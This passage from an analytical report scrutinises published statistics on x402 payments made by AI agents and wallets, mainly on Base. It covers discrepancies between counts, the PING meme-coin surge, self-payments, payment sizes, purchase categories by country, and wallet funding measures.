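The Chainalysis count is only 1.3% higher than that of Ling and colleagues, but it covers 99 more days, from 23 June to the end of September, so the similar totals may not confirm each other. If both counts used the same rule, Base had only 1.8 million x402 payments in those 99 days, or about 18,000 a day. Ling and colleagues counted an average of 145,500 a day from January to June.

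No such collapse happened. Merit Systems' *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026), from the company behind x402scan, reports 13.5 million x402 payments across the networks it covers in the 30 days before 1 July. Bitquery counted 9.7 million authorised transfers on Base in August, or about 313,000 a day. Some of these may not have been x402 payments, but the checkout contract accounts for only a small part of the total.

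Chainalysis also began counting earlier, which should make its total slightly higher. The two counts are nearly equal anyway, most likely because they use different counting rules.

Grigera Naón names the protocol and the blockchain that Chainalysis studied but does not explain how it recognised the payments. Coverage of an earlier Chainalysis count, from June, may offer a clue. Roy, in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, attributes those transactions to "wallets interacting with" x402. Taken literally, this would include everything such a wallet did, even sending leftover USDC back to an exchange. That rule would be broader than the one Ling and colleagues used and should give a higher total, which makes the Chainalysis count harder to explain. However, the phrase may just be a journalist's loose description.

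A narrower rule could explain the numbers in at least two ways. First, Chainalysis might have used a facilitator list without the 20 wallets that Bitquery found, in which case it would have recorded only about a tenth of recent activity. At August's rate, that tenth would add 3.1 million payments to the June total of 136.7 million, for a total of 139.8 million by the end of September.

Chainalysis might instead have excluded payments from a wallet to itself. Ling and colleagues counted 27.5 million of these, and their June total would be 109.2 million without them. Adding 99 days of payments at August's full rate would bring that total to 140.2 million.

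Both estimates are within about 1.3% of 138.5 million, but they imply different growth since June. The Chainalysis count would have been almost flat if its facilitator list was incomplete, but would have grown by more than a quarter if it excluded self-payments. Both estimates are rough because they assume that August was typical and that all of Base's authorised transfers were x402 payments. Monthly counts from Chainalysis would show which estimate is closer.

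The difference between counting payments and counting transactions is too small to explain the discrepancy. One blockchain transaction can contain several payments, but Ling and colleagues found an average of only 1.015 payments per transaction, so counting transactions would lower their total by about 2 million.

The date given for the Chainalysis total could also be wrong. Ishtiaque dates the 138.5 million to the end of the third quarter, while Grigera Naón writes only that the total had passed 138 million "by the third quarter". At the average rate from January to June, the count by Ling and colleagues would have reached 138.5 million in the first week of July. If the Chainalysis total dates from the start of the quarter, the two counts agree.

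## How the count grew from 1,500 to 138 million

Chainalysis has published three running totals for Base: about 1,500 payments in mid-2025, more than 100 million in an analysis from early June 2026, and about 138.5 million at the end of September.

The data behind the June figure probably end in March 2026. Crowdfund Insider gives no cut-off date, but reports that the total was close to zero in the third quarter of 2025, passed 100 million within roughly three quarters, and was growing more slowly by early 2026. If the third quarter of 2025 is the first of those three, the last ended on 31 March.

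Base may have passed 100 million even earlier. By Ling and colleagues' counting rule, it did so shortly before Christmas 2025. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a study of x402's risks, counted 91.5 million transactions on Base between 1 October and 26 December, which would mean the total reached 100 million around New Year. If Chainalysis leaves out payments from a wallet to itself, its own total would not have reached 100 million until March or April.

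Whichever date is right, at least 72% of the 138.5 million payments came before the June analysis. If that analysis's data end in March, Base added at most 38.5 million payments in the following six months, compared with about 100 million in the previous nine months.

### PING and the rush of late 2025

x402 had few users in its first months. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* dates the upturn to early October 2025, with rapid growth from the middle of the month. Later that month came PING, a meme coin (a token that people buy mainly because others are talking about it). To mint PING, meaning to have new tokens created and sent to one's wallet, a buyer had to make a small x402 payment in USDC.

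Buyers minted PING tokens through the same steps the coffee agent used to buy a frost forecast, so every mint added a payment to the x402 count. Speculators who expected the price of PING to rise had a reason to mint repeatedly, and Base's low fees made this cheap. Minting needed no AI model, since a person could start each mint by hand or leave a script running.

In one week of the rush, x402 handled almost a million transactions worth $1.1 million, according to DL News correspondent Gilbert. Ling and colleagues date the take-off on Base to 25 October and link it to PING's launch. They don't count PING mints separately, but they count only 4.1 million x402 payments on Base between 17 September and the end of October, so PING mints in that period made up at most 3% of the 136.7 million payments in the study.

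Minting may have continued into November, along with imitations of PING. Hodge describes much of the commerce in late 2025 as consistent with minting meme tokens. But PING cannot explain most of the surge, because the number of paying wallets fell while payments rose sharply. Ling and colleagues found 175,234 paying wallets on Base in October, 118,764 in November and 46,791 in December. The average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 in October to 920 in December.

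A few operators caused much of this increase. On 13 November, three wallets began sending USDC to themselves. They made 27.1 million such payments, or 42% of Base's total for the month, and stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. In December, two operators known as lnpay and t54 caused another increase.

The largest lasting fall in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day Coinbase's facilitator started charging a tenth of a cent per payment. At that rate, December's 43 million payments would have cost $43,000 if Coinbase had handled them all. A business selling data at 2 cents per request could easily pay this fee from its revenue, but an operator moving its own money in circles would have no revenue to cover it. Some large operators were also winding down in January, and Ling and colleagues do not separate the two causes. The release of x402's second version in December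 had no visible effect on the number of payments.

### Payments per month

A running total never falls, so a slowdown appears only as a flatter line. The table compares the total with the daily rate, using counts by Ling and colleagues. The January figure is the number of paying wallets multiplied by the average number of payments per wallet.

| Period | Payments on Base | Average per day | Running total at the end |
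|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September to 31 October 2025 | 4.1 million | 91,000 | 4.1 million |
| November 2025 | 64.3 million | 2,142,000 | 68.4 million |
| December 2025 | 43.0 million | 1,388,000 | 111.4 million |
| January 2026 | 12.1 million | 391,000 | 123.5 million |
| 1 February to 23 June 2026 | 13.2 million | 92,000 | 136.7 million |

Between February and late June, the running total rose by another 11%, although the daily rate was 96% below November's. Base was handling about as many payments per day as in the weeks before November, so the increase in the total between January and June is not evidence that x402 was still growing.

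Activity picked up again in the summer. Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) reports 11.1 million payments on Base in July, using Artemis data and excluding payments that Artemis flagged as artificial. Bitquery counted 9.7 million in August. If September was similar, Base had about 31 million payments in the third quarter.

Payments then come to roughly 111 million in the last quarter of 2025, an average of about 13 million in each of the next two quarters, and 31 million in the third quarter of 2026. These figures combine three counting rules, so they are too rough to give a growth rate. Even so, the rules differ too little for payments to have grown steadily.

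The summer recovery also depended heavily on a few wallets. Ling and colleagues trace a jump on 9 June to a single wallet that began paying another. The wallet that Bitquery found making three payments a second averaged about 254,000 a day, or four-fifths of Base's daily average for August. If its owner stopped these payments, Base's daily count could fall back to around its spring level. The two studies may have found the same wallet, but neither gives enough detail to confirm it.

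### Activity on other blockchains

The Base count would understate growth if payments had moved to other blockchains, but there was little activity elsewhere in October 2025. Dune counted 3.6 million x402 transactions that month on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, mostly Base, and 44,000 on Solana.

Solana then grew quickly. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* reports that Solana's daily payment count exceeded Base's from late November. Solana is unlikely to have kept that lead for long, because Ling and colleagues counted 49.5 million payments on Solana over their 280-day study, compared with 43 million on Base in December alone.

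Weekly figures from Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026) show how far activity had spread by August. They compare the record week for x402 with its busiest week of 2026 up to that point:

| Blockchain | Record week, November 2025 | Week of 17 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 18.7 million | 4.2 million |
| Solana | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Others | 0.1 million | 1.2 million |
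| Total | 20.1 million | 8.7 million |

Base's share fell from 93% to 48%, so its count was no longer a good measure of x402 as a whole. But the move to other blockchains doesn't explain the decline since November, because the total across all blockchains was less than half the record. The weekly figure for Base in August looks high compared with Bitquery's 9.7 million for the whole month. Either that week was unusually busy or the two sources count differently.

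Cryptopolitan interprets Solana's growth as real deployment by developers, but offers no evidence about who made the payments. Ling and colleagues found that a single recipient had received 64.5% of Solana's payments up to June, which is a reason to doubt that interpretation.

Polygon, another low-fee blockchain, briefly appeared to have overtaken Base because it handled more money, though Base had more payments. Sandmark reported on 3 August that Polygon handled $29.0 million in July and Base $2.2 million. Since October 2025, Polygon had handled $38.8 million in payments not flagged as artificial, more than twice Base's $18.3 million. But Polygon had only roughly 7 million payments in July, with between 224,000 and 248,000 on almost every day, while Base had 11.1 million.

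Sandmark itself doubts that Polygon's growth was broad-based. The steady daily count looks more like one large automated process than thousands of separate customers. Polygon was also running a $1 million programme that refunded transaction fees to facilitators.

Polygon's lead in dollars had disappeared by mid-August, at least in Cryptopolitan's figures. They show $33,633 on Polygon in the week of 17 August, compared with an average of about $6.5 million a week in Sandmark's July data. One large user may have left, or Sandmark's data may include large transfers that Cryptopolitan's leave out, as happened with the bridge payments in Bitquery's data. Either way, July's figures are weak evidence of a lasting shift from Base to Polygon.

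The other blockchains in Sandmark's analysis had little activity. Arbitrum and Avalanche together had 46,736 payments in July, with averages between $27 and $36 on the two networks. Sandmark considers these payments genuine financial settlement, but Bitquery's findings suggest that some of the money on Arbitrum was being moved between blockchains through a bridge. BNB Chain hosted 61.7% of all agents registered under ERC-8004, but its agent payments in July totaled $15.

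MPP, the protocol from Stripe and Tempo, adds little to these totals. Visa reported 115,000 transactions for MPP's first weeks, about as many as Base handled every nine hours in August. Dune now tracks MPP alongside x402, but it counts only MPP payments that settle on Tempo's blockchain and leaves out those made by card.

By mid-October, x402 had handled more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million on all blockchains, according to FintecDaily. Subtracting the 138 million that Chainalysis counted on Base leaves about 27 million for all other blockchains, far fewer than the 49.5 million that Ling and colleagues found on Solana alone by June. FintecDaily's total must therefore count payments by a narrower rule, so it can't be compared with the 198.9 million payments TRM Labs reported in September to measure how much x402 grew after that.

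### Is the trend exponential?

Grigera Naón says agentic commerce has grown exponentially so far, and Jardine expects that to continue. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If the running total of payments grows this way, the number of new payments must also multiply by that factor each quarter.

The total on Base rose sharply in late 2025 and much more slowly afterwards, so growth was not exponential over the whole period. Going from 1,500 payments to 138.5 million takes about 16.5 doublings, or one every four weeks if spread evenly over 15 months. At that pace, the total would have grown from 100 million at the end of March 2026 to nearly 10 billion by the end of September, but it rose by less than 40%.

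Jardine bases his forecast on network effects, which he told *Fortune* "act like magnets for more activity". He expects more online platforms to accept agent payments.

x402 is well suited to such effects because buyers and sellers don't need accounts with each other. A weather service that adopts x402 on Base can immediately sell to every funded wallet there, and a new wallet can buy from every existing seller. With 1,000 wallets and 100 sellers, there are 100,000 possible pairs of buyer and seller. Doubling both numbers gives 400,000. A wider choice of sellers makes a wallet more useful to developers, and more wallets give the next seller a stronger reason to join. Purchases also take up none of a person's time when agents make them without approval, so human attention would not limit their number.

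This argument is compatible with the collapse in early 2026. Speculators and operators paying themselves made many of the payments in late 2025, and their departure could have hidden steady growth in purchases of useful services. Two findings from Chainalysis's June analysis fit that possibility. Crowdfund Insider reports that, over six months, wallets that began with a test payment to themselves became four times as likely to go on to pay others. The share of wallets that stayed active from week to week also rose overall, though with large swings.

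Payments across all blockchains also grew, from under 1 million a week in March to 8.7 million a week in mid-August, according to Cryptopolitan. That is equivalent to doubling about every seven weeks, but two counts are too few to distinguish exponential growth from a single jump, and a few very active wallets account for much of the increase.

More direct evidence suggests that network effects are weak. If sellers benefited from each other's customers, many wallets would buy from more than one seller. Ling and colleagues compared the 40 largest recipients on Base and found that an average pair shared only 0.36% of their combined paying wallets, and more than half of the pairs shared none. This test is limited because many of the largest recipients belonged to operators moving their own money, and genuine sellers may share more customers.

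Hodge tried to isolate payments by likely agents and found no sustained growth in those either. The number of these likely agents rose in the spring of 2026, peaked around the middle of the year and then fell. They spent about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Hodge's test may miss agents that repeatedly pay one seller a fixed price, so the true amounts could be higher, but the result does not support the idea that speculative payments were hiding exponential growth in agent payments.

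Chainalysis could test Jardine's forecast by publishing quarterly counts of new payments, with self-payments shown separately. Growth by a similar factor over four or more quarters would support the forecast, especially if the numbers of independent buyers and of sellers they used also rose. Flat or falling counts would count against it, as would growth from a handful of wallets.

The next milestone for the running total will be much weaker evidence of growth, because the total rises even when quarterly activity is flat. If Base had 30 million payments in the third quarter of 2026 and the same number in each of the next two quarters, the total would rise from 138.5 million to 198.5 million by the end of March 2027. If payments doubled each quarter instead, it would reach 318.5 million.

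## How large the payments are and what they buy

Most x402 payments on Base are for a few cents or less, but a small number of larger ones account for most of the money. Chainalysis reported in October that more than 87% of payments were below 10 cents, and FintecDaily adds that the most common size was between 1 and 10 cents. Roy reports that, in Chainalysis's June analysis, payments above $1 made up about 95% of the money by early 2026, up from 49% in early 2025.

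An invented set of 1,000 payments shows how both findings can hold:

| Size of payment | Number | Total | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a cent | 870 | $4.35 | 87.0% | 1.4% |
| 10 cents | 118 | $11.80 | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| $25.30 | 12 | $303.60 | 1.2% | 94.9% |
| All | 1,000 | $319.75 | 100% | 100% |

The average payment in this set is 32 cents, the same as Ling and colleagues found on Base, but no payment is close to that size. A seller who charged 32 cents, thinking it was the usual price, would be charging 64 times what most of these buyers pay. Even if the 870 small payments were for 2 cents each, which is within the most common range, the 12 large payments would still make up 91% of the money.

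The set also roughly fits the rest of the June breakdown. GOAT Network (2026), a blockchain project, reports that payments between 10 cents and $1 fell from 46% of the value in early 2025 to 4% in early 2026. By subtraction, payments below 10 cents fell from about 5% to 1%.

The two Chainalysis findings cover different periods, however, and may never have both been true in the same month. The 87% figure appears to cover all payments up to the third quarter of 2026, most of which were made in November and December 2025. The 95% figure covers early 2026, when Base had far fewer payments.

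### Have payments become larger?

GOAT Network interprets the rise from 49% to 95% as a shift from experimenting to purposefully buying data, model use, searches and bookings. FintecDaily suggests that agents now rent computing power by the hour and buy datasets in bulk. Neither source links any of the large payments to such a purchase.

The 49% figure is a poor starting point for a trend because it is based on few payments. Coinbase released x402 in May 2025, so "early 2025" can only mean the protocol's first weeks or months, and Base had seen only about 1,500 payments by the middle of that year. If those payments averaged 10 cents, they totaled $150, and a single $75 payment would have made up half of that.

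By August 2026, the average payment across all blockchains had fallen to just under 4 cents, from tens of cents in late 2025, according to Cryptopolitan. At 4 cents each, 1,000 payments total $40, so the large payments among them can't have totaled more than that, compared with $304 in the invented set. They could still have made up 95% of the value, but only if the remaining payments averaged about a fifth of a cent. Cryptopolitan sees the low average as a sign that the protocol is working as intended, with agents making more requests without spending much more money.

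### What the few large payments could be

Hodge grouped identifiable sellers on Base by function and found that a single payment contract dominated their sales in the first half of 2026. A payment contract is a program on the blockchain that collects money, possibly for many shops, so its address does not show what the buyer received.

Hodge does not name the contract. It may be the Coinbase checkout contract that Bitquery found, which online shops use and whose payments averaged about $41 in August. If so, many of the large payments were ordinary online purchases, and people rather than AI agents may have made them. The payment sizes fit, but that is weak evidence that the two contracts are the same.

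Token mints could also account for some of the large payments. In one week of the PING rush, x402 transactions averaged about $1.10. Mints would matter more if the 95% covers all payments up to early 2026 than if it covers only the first months of that year. A mint priced at exactly $1 would count as large under GOAT Network's description, which includes payments of $1 or more, but not under Roy's, which includes only those exceeding $1.

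Some large payments bought nothing. Ling and colleagues classify 54% of the payment value on Base as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money stayed within a closed group of wallets. If payments above $1 made up 95% of that same value, smaller payments could account for at most 5 percentage points of the fictitious share, so at least 49% of all the value would have come from fictitious payments above $1.

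The counting rule also affects the 95% figure much more than the 87% figure. If Chainalysis counted even a few thousand large authorised transfers unrelated to x402, the share of large payments would rise sharply, but the share of payments below 10 cents would hardly change.

### Comparison with Visa

Visa processes about $14.5 trillion a year, or nearly $28 million a minute. It handles the $44.1 million that Ling and colleagues counted on Base over 280 days in just over a minute and a half. Keyrock's $73 million, the highest published total, equals less than three minutes of Visa's volume. In May 2026, Fortune described this form of commerce as "incredibly small and experimental".

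The usual objection to judging this new market for tiny payments by card volumes is that cards are too expensive for purchases of a few cents. Visa distinguishes "macro" from "micro" agentic commerce. In macro commerce, an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person and pays a normal consumer price, for which cards work well. Micro commerce consists of small, frequent payments between programs, usually well under a dollar, for which Visa considers stablecoins a good fit.

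At prices this low, a market can be busy and still have a very small dollar total. Agents would have to make 4.8 trillion 3-cent purchases a year, or about 153,000 every second, to reach 1% of Visa's dollar volume. A weather service that sells forecasts for a cent each could have plenty of satisfied customers long before agent payments reach that level.

But the reply applies to only a small part of the money. In the invented set, payments of 10 cents or less make up 5% of the value. The same share of the $44.1 million on Base would be about $2.2 million. Most of the rest would be payments that cards can handle for a fee of a few per cent, so a comparison with cards is fair for these larger purchases.

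FintecDaily prefers a comparison with decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain handle lending and trading. Deposits were below $1 billion in 2019 and peaked above $180 billion within about three years. This shows that a small total can grow quickly, but FintecDaily picked an example that succeeded. Also, unlike deposits, which are money people leave in a system, x402 totals add up payments, so the same dollar can be counted many times.

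It would be more useful to compare the tiny payments with what developers spend on the same services by other means. Fortune reports that developers typically pay for data through monthly subscriptions charged to a card. If x402 took over a growing share of that spending, it could matter to data sellers even while its total remained negligible for Visa.

### What wallets paid for

FintecDaily's account of the October report describes four categories of purchase. The largest is model use, in which an agent pays to run someone else's AI model. The coffee agent, for instance, could pay a more capable model to check its draft briefing for mistakes. FintecDaily gives possible prices of 2 cents for answering a question and 8 cents for generating code.

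The next category is data and search, which includes current prices, news summaries, analyses of blockchain activity and searches for academic papers. The coffee agent's frost forecast would presumably belong here.

In a code audit, an agent sends code to a service that looks for security flaws and returns a report. Most of the audit payments from wallets in China went to AgentLISA, which automatically audits smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, like the USDC contract. A flaw in a smart contract can let a thief take the money the contract controls, so a developer has good reason to pay for an audit before publishing one.

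The fourth category, financial information, includes market data. FintecDaily also lists prices under data and search, so the coffee agent's price series could belong in either category.

Grigera Naón names similar purchases in her own account of the report: up-to-date information, help from a more capable model and automated checks of code. She also mentions computing power. The categories are therefore fairly well supported, but her article has no shares by country. For those, FintecDaily is the only source:

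| Category | US wallets | Wallets in China |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 88.1% | 0.1% |
| Data and search | 23.2% | Not given |
| Code audits | Not given | About 90% |
| Financial information | Not given | 46.7% |

FintecDaily does not say whether these are shares of payments or of dollars. The two could differ greatly if a few payments account for most of the money. It also makes at least one mistake elsewhere, naming Coinbase and AWS as the founders of the x402 Foundation when Cloudflare and Coinbase had announced it. Anyone relying on the decimals should check them in the Chainalysis report.

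The shares also don't show how large each category is. Wallets in China could make 90% of the payments for code audits whether there were 1,000 audits or 10 million. The categories cannot describe all 138 million payments, because at least some were made by wallets paying themselves and bought nothing.

What the payments bought changed greatly over time, which a breakdown for the whole period would hide. Besides token minting, Hodge found a burst of payments to one AI analysis service in late 2025. AI services became prominent again in mid-2026, but the money reached them through a router, a service that passes agents' payments on to other sellers.

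### How an analyst assigns a purchase to a category

To classify a purchase, an analyst has to find out who owns the seller's address and what they sell. The analyst can, for example, look up the address in the Bazaar, Coinbase's directory, where each listing includes a service's name and the address that receives its payments. If the coffee agent sent its 1 cent to the address in the weather service's listing, the analyst can classify the payment as a purchase of data.

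The Bazaar directory identified only about one in 190 of the addresses that received payments. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings in it that accepted payment on Base, but these led to just 811 different addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment. There were 116,781 receiving addresses in the whole study.

Ling and colleagues found no link between payer and recipient for $12.8 million of the payments on Base. Only $187,861 of that, about 1.5%, went to services in the directory. The other recipients may include private services that never advertised, but no one can tell what they sold from their addresses alone.

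Even a match may not show what an agent bought, because a company that sells both weather forecasts and AI model use might collect all its income at one address. When an agent pays through a router, the ledger shows the payment to the router, but the agent may have bought a search, a forecast or an answer from a model. Sellers also write their own listings, and an analyst cannot always test them. When Ling and colleagues sent requests to the 910 web hosts in the Base listings, only 474 responded with a valid request for payment.

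The breakdown also depends on how services are categorized. AgentLISA, an automated code auditor that runs on an AI model, could count as either a code audit or model use. If Chainalysis had put it under model use, China's share of wallets in that category would probably have been well above 0.1%. Hodge uses different categories, including one for AI and agent services and another for data and developer tools, so the two breakdowns are not directly comparable.

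### How an analyst assigns a wallet to a country

A wallet address has no nationality either, and neither Grigera Naón nor FintecDaily explains how Chainalysis assigned one. One possible method comes from a competitor, TRM Labs, whose *Q1 2026 Global Crypto Adoption Index* combines blockchain data on exchanges and similar companies with estimates of where their websites' visitors are. If an exchange handled $10 million and 30% of its visitors were in Canada, this method would credit Canada with $3 million.

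That can produce a national total but cannot show which wallets are Canadian. To calculate Canada's share of code audits, an analyst would need a clue to where the buyers' wallets are based, such as which exchange sent each wallet its first deposit.

For AI agents, such clues are likely to point too often to the United States. A coffee developer in Brazil might buy USDC on an American exchange, or run the agent on AWS with a Coinbase wallet. Ling and colleagues note that companies supplying agent wallets often fund all their customers' wallets from one account, so customers in Brazil, India and the US could look alike on the ledger. The hours when a wallet is active might help locate a person, but they may not help locate an agent's user, because an agent can work through the night.

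China poses a different problem because its ban on cryptocurrency leaves no regulated mainland exchange to help locate a wallet's owner. Chainalysis still assigns personal wallets to the country. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reports Chainalysis's finding that mainland users sent stablecoins directly to one another, which leaves American and European companies to verify for themselves who owns a wallet. People who use stablecoins despite a ban have a reason to hide their location, so some wallets in China are probably labeled as belonging to another country.

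### Why US and Chinese wallets might buy different things

Chainalysis attributes China's 0.1% share of model use to "AI nationalism", according to FintecDaily. Chinese developers can use domestic open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen for free, so they have little need to buy access to foreign ones over x402.

Free domestic models are a plausible reason, but this explanation doesn't depend on nationalism, since a developer might choose DeepSeek because it costs less. Open models still need computing power, but a developer in China can use their own machines or rent from a local company in yuan, and neither leaves a payment on Base. The 0.1% therefore measures how rarely wallets with a Chinese label buy model use over x402, and it could be just as low if their owners used AI all day.

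Another possible reason is that American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have restricted the use of their models in China. A developer who got around the restrictions would probably also hide their location when paying, and Chainalysis might then assign the wallet to another country.

The ban on cryptocurrency cannot by itself explain the pattern. It should discourage all x402 purchases made from China, whether for model use or code audits, yet wallets in China dominate one category and barely appear in the other.

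FintecDaily links the high US share of model use (88.1%) to the strong market position of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This confuses where sellers are with where buyers are, since American companies could lead the market and still have most of their customers abroad. Wallets funded through American exchanges and platforms might explain some of the US share, but they should also have raised the US share of data and search, which is only 23.2%.

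The simplest explanation for China's 90% share of code audit payments is AgentLISA. If this one service has many customers in China, or a few very active ones, it could produce that share without any national difference in what agents buy. Suppose AgentLISA received 950 of 1,000 audit payments, including 890 from wallets in China. If 10 of the other 50 payments also came from China, China's share would be 90% overall but 20% at other auditors.

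## How soon wallets spend and how often they are refilled

Chainalysis also tracked how quickly people put their wallets to use and whether they kept adding money. Combining the accounts by Grigera Naón and FintecDaily gives three comparisons:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from first deposit to first payment | 73 days (late 2025) | 18 minutes (third quarter of 2026) |
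| Share of new wallets that spent within an hour | 4% (no date given) | 67% (most recent data) |
| Share of qualifying active wallets that received another deposit within 30 days | 70.6% (third quarter of 2025) | 89.3% (second quarter of 2026) |

### What each measure counts

If the coffee developer sends the first USDC to a new wallet at 9:00 and the agent buys a frost forecast at 9:18, the time to first payment is 18 minutes. A median of 18 minutes means that half the wallets took that long or less, but it doesn't show how long the others took. About a third of new wallets took more than an hour, and some may have taken weeks.

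Grigera Naón measures the time from a wallet's first deposit, while FintecDaily measures it from the wallet's creation. These starting points may be the same, because creating an ordinary wallet leaves no record on the blockchain. An analyst would usually have to date the creation from the wallet's first transaction, which is often a deposit.

Which payment ends the wait matters more. Grigera Naón refers to a wallet's first payment of any kind, while FintecDaily refers to its first x402 payment. If someone traded tokens from a wallet for months before using x402, all those months would count as delay under FintecDaily's description.

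The coffee developer's wallet would count as repeat-funded if it received $20 on 1 June and another $10 on 20 June. Grigera Naón compares the latest share with "a year earlier", but FintecDaily's quarters are only nine months apart. Chainalysis probably stopped at the second quarter of 2026 because a wallet first funded in late September had not had its full 30 days when the report came out on 14 October.

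Neither account explains which wallets qualify. Chainalysis may only have required that 30 days had passed since the first deposit. It may also have required a minimum number of payments, or some activity late in the 30 days. Requiring late activity would exclude most wallets whose owners tried x402 and stopped. Suppose 1,000 wallets receive a first deposit, 600 of their owners try x402 once and stop, and 360 of the other 400 add more money. The refill rate is 90% among the 400 wallets still in use, but 36% among all 1,000.

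### What Chainalysis infers

Chainalysis interprets repeat funding as a sign of continuing work. FintecDaily draws a similar conclusion from all three measures, describing the wallets as parts of automated systems that spend money as soon as it arrives and then receive more.

The coffee briefing would fit this description. A developer who creates a wallet for a weekly task has reason to start the agent right away and to add money for as long as the briefing is useful. Someone who is only curious about x402 might leave a few dollars in a wallet and forget about it.

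These measures are also less distorted by a few very active wallets than the payment count is, because each wallet counts once no matter how many payments it makes. The three wallets behind November 2025's self-payments would hardly affect a median taken over thousands of wallets.

But this also means the measures describe few of the payments. According to Copper's *Opening bell*, a newsletter from a digital asset company, 1% of wallets make more than 90% of x402 transactions. The typical wallet is among the other 99%, so its owner could be starting to spend sooner and refilling more often without adding much to the 138 million total.

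An operator could also easily distort measures based on wallets by creating more of them. It could send a cent to each of 10,000 new wallets and have each one pay it back through x402 within minutes. At less than a cent in fees per transfer, this would cost under $200. There is no evidence that anyone did this to influence the Chainalysis figures, but an operator might do the same to test its own system.

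### Old wallets in late 2025

The fall from 73 days to 18 minutes could reflect a change in who was using x402. Roy reports that the meme coin PING attracted many early users. People who already traded tokens on Base could mint it from wallets they had used for months.

The delay between a wallet's first deposit and its first x402 payment may not show how quickly an agent spends an allowance. If a wallet made its first x402 payment on 25 October 2025, at the start of the PING rush, a delay of 73 days would mean that its first deposit arrived on 13 August. That was long before the rush, so the owner almost certainly had another purpose for the money. A wallet that made its first payment on the same day but received its first deposit on 1 January 2025 would have a delay of 297 days, and x402 did not exist for the first 125 of them.

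By the third quarter of 2026, developers had better ways to give an agent a wallet. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets let software hold USDC and transact on its own, according to Dune, and Amazon's payment service for agents became generally available in August. A developer can create a wallet with one of these tools, fund it and start the agent in one sitting, which could easily take 18 minutes.

Other new tools could lengthen the delay. Someone who pays through Base MCP, for example, may have opened their Base account years earlier.

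The median time to payment can change sharply when the mix of wallets changes, even if each kind of wallet is as fast as before. Suppose 40 of 100 wallets pay within 10 minutes and the other 60 pay after 80 days. The median is 80 days. If 60 wallets are fast and 40 are slow, the median drops to 10 minutes or less.

The share of wallets that spend within an hour is therefore a better guide to the size of the change than the median, which fell by a factor of more than 5,800. The share rose about 17-fold, from 4% to 67%. That is still a very large rise, and it supports the part of Chainalysis's interpretation about wallets created for a purpose. It doesn't show that agents themselves became faster or that their purchases were useful.

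The shift in purchases that Hodge found also suggests that the users changed. People who minted meme coins in late 2025 and developers who bought AI services through a router in mid-2026 were probably mostly different people.

### Too little time to observe slow wallets

Another problem arises if Chainalysis grouped wallets by the quarter of their first deposit. A wallet that first received money in August 2026 and waits 120 days to spend it will have made no payment by the end of September, so it drops out of the median.

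In this invented example, wallets behave identically in both quarters. Of every 100, 40 pay after 10 minutes and 60 after 120 days. The analyst looks at the ledger on 30 September 2026:

| | First deposit in fourth quarter of 2025 | First deposit in third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets that received a deposit | 100 | 100 |
| Paid after 10 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| Paid after 120 days | 60 | 0 so far |
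| Median delay among wallets that have paid | 120 days | 10 minutes |
| Share of paying wallets that paid within an hour | 40% | 100% |

The median appears to fall sharply only because the analyst looked too early. Including all 100 wallets would solve the problem in this example, since 40% paid within an hour in both quarters. An analyst can't do that with the real ledger, because millions of Base wallets hold money and nothing marks the ones whose owners will use x402 next month.

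The practical solution is to give every quarter the same observation period. If the analyst counts only first payments made within 30 days of the first deposit, both quarters in the example have 40 paying wallets and a median of 10 minutes.

Lack of time probably cannot explain the whole change that Chainalysis found. In late 2025, half of the wallets paid within 73 days, and about 4% within an hour if that undated figure is from the same period. Suppose wallets in the third quarter of 2026 behaved the same way and their first deposits were spread evenly over its 92 days. Wallets from the first 19 days had at least 73 days to pay before the quarter ended, so at least half of them would have done so. Of the rest, at least 4% would have paid:

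(19/92 × 50%) + (73/92 × 4%) ≈ 13.5%

Wallets that paid within an hour would account for 4 of these 13.5 percentage points, or about 30% of the wallets that had paid, well short of 67%. The two percentages could match only if most first deposits came late in the quarter, which is possible because Amazon's service became generally available on 18 August.

Old wallets and lack of time cannot both explain the fall, because each explanation requires a different way of grouping wallets. If Chainalysis grouped wallets by first deposit, the late 2025 group contains no wallets from before that period. If it grouped them by first payment, the group can include older wallets, but every wallet in it has already made a payment, so none had too little time to make one.

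Grigera Naón's reference to "new wallets" slightly suggests grouping by first deposit. But the 73 days fit better with grouping by first payment, because people who opened a wallet to mint PING would have spent the money almost immediately.

### Why a wallet might receive another deposit

Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in repeat funding. Even if the 70.6% came from only 100 wallets, its 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, half the increase. But that calculation assumes the wallets are independent. If one operator controlled 20 of the 100, its funding habits could move the share by up to 20 points.

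The earlier quarter is also an odd baseline, because x402 had few users before October 2025. If Chainalysis included any wallet that used x402 later, its group for the third quarter of 2025 would contain many token traders' wallets. A trader might have opened and funded a wallet on 13 August, added money on 1 September to buy a token, and used x402 to mint PING in late October. That wallet would count as refilled within 30 days, although neither deposit had anything to do with x402.

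The refill rate also depends on how people divide their deposits. Suppose the coffee agent spends $2 a week. If its developer deposits $20 at the start, the wallet needs no refill for ten weeks and fails the 30-day test, even though the agent keeps working. If the developer instead deposits $2 every Monday to limit what a faulty agent could waste, the wallet passes. More cautious budgeting could therefore raise the refill rate without agents doing any more work.

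Spending seems too low to require many refills. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) attributes $32,900 in payments on Base to 5,620 buyers over 30 days, as of 12 October. They spent an average of $5.85 each, so a $20 deposit would last more than three months. These figures are minimums because they include only payments that x402intel could match to a seller in its catalogue, and buyers may have spent more elsewhere. Still, if nine in ten wallets receive another deposit within a month, many of the deposits are probably very small or meant for something other than x402.

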